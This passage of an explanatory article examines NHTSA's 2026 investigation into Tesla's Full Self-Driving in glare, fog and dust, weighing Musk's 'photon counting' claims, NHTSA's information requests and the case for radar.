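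Musk said that a car can therefore drive "pretty much straight at the sun" and can also see in what looks like the blackest night. Langan asked again whether the camera could see with direct glare on it, and Musk said yes. He claimed less for fog, saying that Tesla's system sees in it as well as people do, or probably slightly better than the average person. He did not address dust. In its March 2026 summary, NHTSA described the claimed capability as eliminating the degradation caused by glare.

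Tesla may have mentioned photon counting publicly before the call. NHTSA's later letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), refers to Tesla's December 2024 release notes for FSD version 13.2.1 in a sentence that covers both photon counting and improved handling of blocked cameras. It is unclear whether the release notes mentioned both or only the second.

Despite its name, the method uses an ordinary sensor rather than a single-photon camera, so its raw values are photon counts only in a loose sense. Musk described a network that receives these values without the usual tone mapping.

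Tesla gave NHTSA more detail about the method in a July 2025 presentation, which it asked the agency to keep confidential. The covering letter, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), mentions data captured in low visibility with direct photon counting. Tesla therefore has at least some recordings of the method in use, but the public can't see them.

### What raw values can recover and what they can't

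Bypassing the ISP helps when the sensor recorded a difference that the processing then removed. Suppose a 12-bit sensor, with a maximum value of 4,095, records two surfaces, one 20% brighter than the other. An ISP doubles every value to brighten the dark parts of the scene, then clips the result at the maximum and gamma-encodes it to 8 bits. The table shows what a network would receive with and without this processing.

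| Situation | Raw values | Finished picture |
|---|---|---|
| Medium brightness | 1,000 and 1,200 | 184 and 200 |
| Bright, but below saturation | 3,000 and 3,600 | 255 and 255 |
| Too bright for the sensor | 4,095 and 4,095 | 255 and 255 |
| Dim (100 and 120), with 1,000 of scattered light on each | 1,100 and 1,120 | 192 and 194 |

Raw input makes a decisive difference only in the second row, where the processing has erased the edge between the two surfaces but the raw values still contain it. If Tesla's old processing often erased such edges near the sun, bypassing it could have improved detection considerably. A gentler tone curve could also have kept the edge, so how much bypassing would have helped depends on how good the old processing was.

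In the third row, the pixels saturated before any processing. A shorter exposure would have separated the two surfaces but made the shadows noisier. The most extreme driving scenes exceed the sensor's range, and raw input doesn't extend it.

The fourth row is the earlier example of veiling glare, with one electron per level. The difference between the two surfaces falls to 0.6 times the noise in a single pixel, and averaging over 100 pixels would raise this ratio to 6. A detector might still find a large, nearby car through the veil, but it would probably miss a distant car that covers four pixels. The same is largely true of the finished picture, which keeps most of the remaining difference. Musk's explanation that processing causes the washed-out look leaves out light that scatters in the windscreen and lens.

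Fog reduces contrast before the light reaches the car, and each metre of fog reduces it by the same proportion. If an object 100 metres away keeps 5% of its original contrast, one at 50 metres keeps about 22%. An object 20% brighter than its background would then appear about 4.5% brighter at 50 metres and 1% brighter at 100 metres. Recording brightness in finer steps can help a network use the remaining contrast, but noise limits how much it helps, as it does when light scatters inside the camera. Dense dust has a similar effect and can also block the view completely.

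Electrek mentions another problem, condensation between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover. NHTSA's documents don't list it as a cause of the crashes. Raw input wouldn't remove the condensation, so the car would still have to detect the blur.

In tests on other cameras, the gain from raw input ranged from almost nothing to several points of mAP, and networks often did worse on raw values when nothing replaced the tone curve. Tesla's network presumably compresses the values itself. No public test compares FSD's detection with and without the ISP.

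### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests on 2 July 2026, several of them about photon counting. The agency asked for a technical description of the method, including how far it reduces or eliminates glare, and a list of the hardware and FSD versions in which it is active, possible or planned. It also asked for all tests of the method in reduced visibility, with their results, and the internal communications from the method's development.

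For each crash, Tesla has to state whether the car had photon counting installed and whether the method would have improved detection and the system's response. This information is essential for judging the claim, because crashes in cars that already had photon counting would show that it is not a complete remedy, but if none of the cars had it, the crashes would be little evidence of how well it works.

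Tesla's figure of three out of nine crashes refers to the update of the degradation detection system, so it doesn't answer this question. In its request for information on each crash, NHTSA lists photon counting separately from a "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which appears to be part of the software that recognises poor visibility. NHTSA also asks for the number and type of visibility alerts before each crash, the time between the last alert and the impact, the car's speed, and any video. The investigation counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it, which includes cases where the driver took over at the last moment.

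NHTSA also asks how the failsafe software was trained to recognise poor visibility. It wants to know how many training, validation and test examples contained fog, glare or dust, and how often the software classified them correctly. It also asks what cut-off triggers the failsafe, and whether Tesla changed it because of photon counting. Such a change could be reasonable if the network performs better in glare with photon counting. But if Tesla overestimated the improvement, the car would warn less often in conditions where raw values can't help, such as dense fog.

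NHTSA also wants Tesla to report four time intervals: from when an obscured area first appears until the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision to stay on or disengage, from detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement. These intervals would show which step delayed a late warning. Tesla must also list the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all, and give the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

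NHTSA is also requiring Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any increase in missed hazards. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to notice the alert. Frequent false alarms are one possible reason, but Tesla's explanation is not public.

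A driver's vigilance also depends on what the company has promised. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla says FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk says it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post with a video that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

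### Radar as a supplement to cameras

In the same letter, NHTSA requests everything related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. The request includes the tests behind the document, internal discussion of it, and an explanation of how it relates to any design change. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision alone.

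The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss. That guess is reasonable, but it is based on the document's title. NHTSA has the document and has not published its date, author or conclusions.

Radar is physically well suited to these conditions. Car radar commonly works at 77 GHz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. That is several hundred times the size of a typical fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog with little loss. Radar also emits its own signal, and sunlight doesn't affect it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that many cars not marketed as self-driving already use radar, for example for adaptive cruise control.

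Musk publicly defended switching radar off by saying that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, and that people drive with eyes and brains. The first point has some merit. At a distance of 100 metres, a simple radar with an antenna 10 centimetres wide can separate objects only if they are at least about 4 metres apart, which is more than the width of a traffic lane. It may be unable to tell a stopped car from a sign beside the road. If radar and cameras disagree, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice can make the car brake for no reason.

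This objection is weaker for modern imaging radar, which has finer resolution. In private messages to Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, Musk agreed that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said that no such radar existed. Lambert pointed to existing products, and Musk did not respond to that. Musk also wrote that adding radar would make the system less safe, apparently meaning ordinary radar, so Electrek overstated the exchange when it later summarised it as an admission that radar with vision is safer. Electrek also reports that Tesla engineers had warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them.

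Radar could help with both tasks in NHTSA's investigation. It might detect a vehicle that the cameras miss, and it could help the car notice that its cameras are impaired. If radar repeatedly detects a moving vehicle 60 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, that mismatch is a reason to warn the driver. No public document estimates how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented, and the answer would depend on the radar and on how the software combined the two sensors.

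### Tesla's answer and the current status

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were originally due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla said it needed more time to find and compile the material.

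As of early December 2026, Tesla's answers don't appear to be public, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a recall or closed the case. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash in mid-October, describes the investigation as under way. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027. The analysis could provide the basis for a recall, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). Tesla did not immediately comment when the agency opened the analysis.

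Much of the evidence may stay confidential. In December 2024, Tesla asked for confidential treatment of material in its first response, arguing in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that competitors could use the material to improve their own technology. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that Tesla asked to keep an entire later response confidential, so there is no public version. Tesla made similar requests in December 2025, for data on 22 reported incidents, and in March 2026, for data on eight. The March request came nine days before the engineering analysis began.

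A separate court case suggests that such secrecy could last. The Washington Post sued for access to Tesla safety records, and in 2026 a federal judge ruled that Tesla's hardware and software versions and its crash descriptions are confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge was not persuaded that data on the conditions in which the system is designed to operate are also confidential. If NHTSA treats the new answers the same way, it may learn which of the crashed cars had photon counting but be unable to publish the list.
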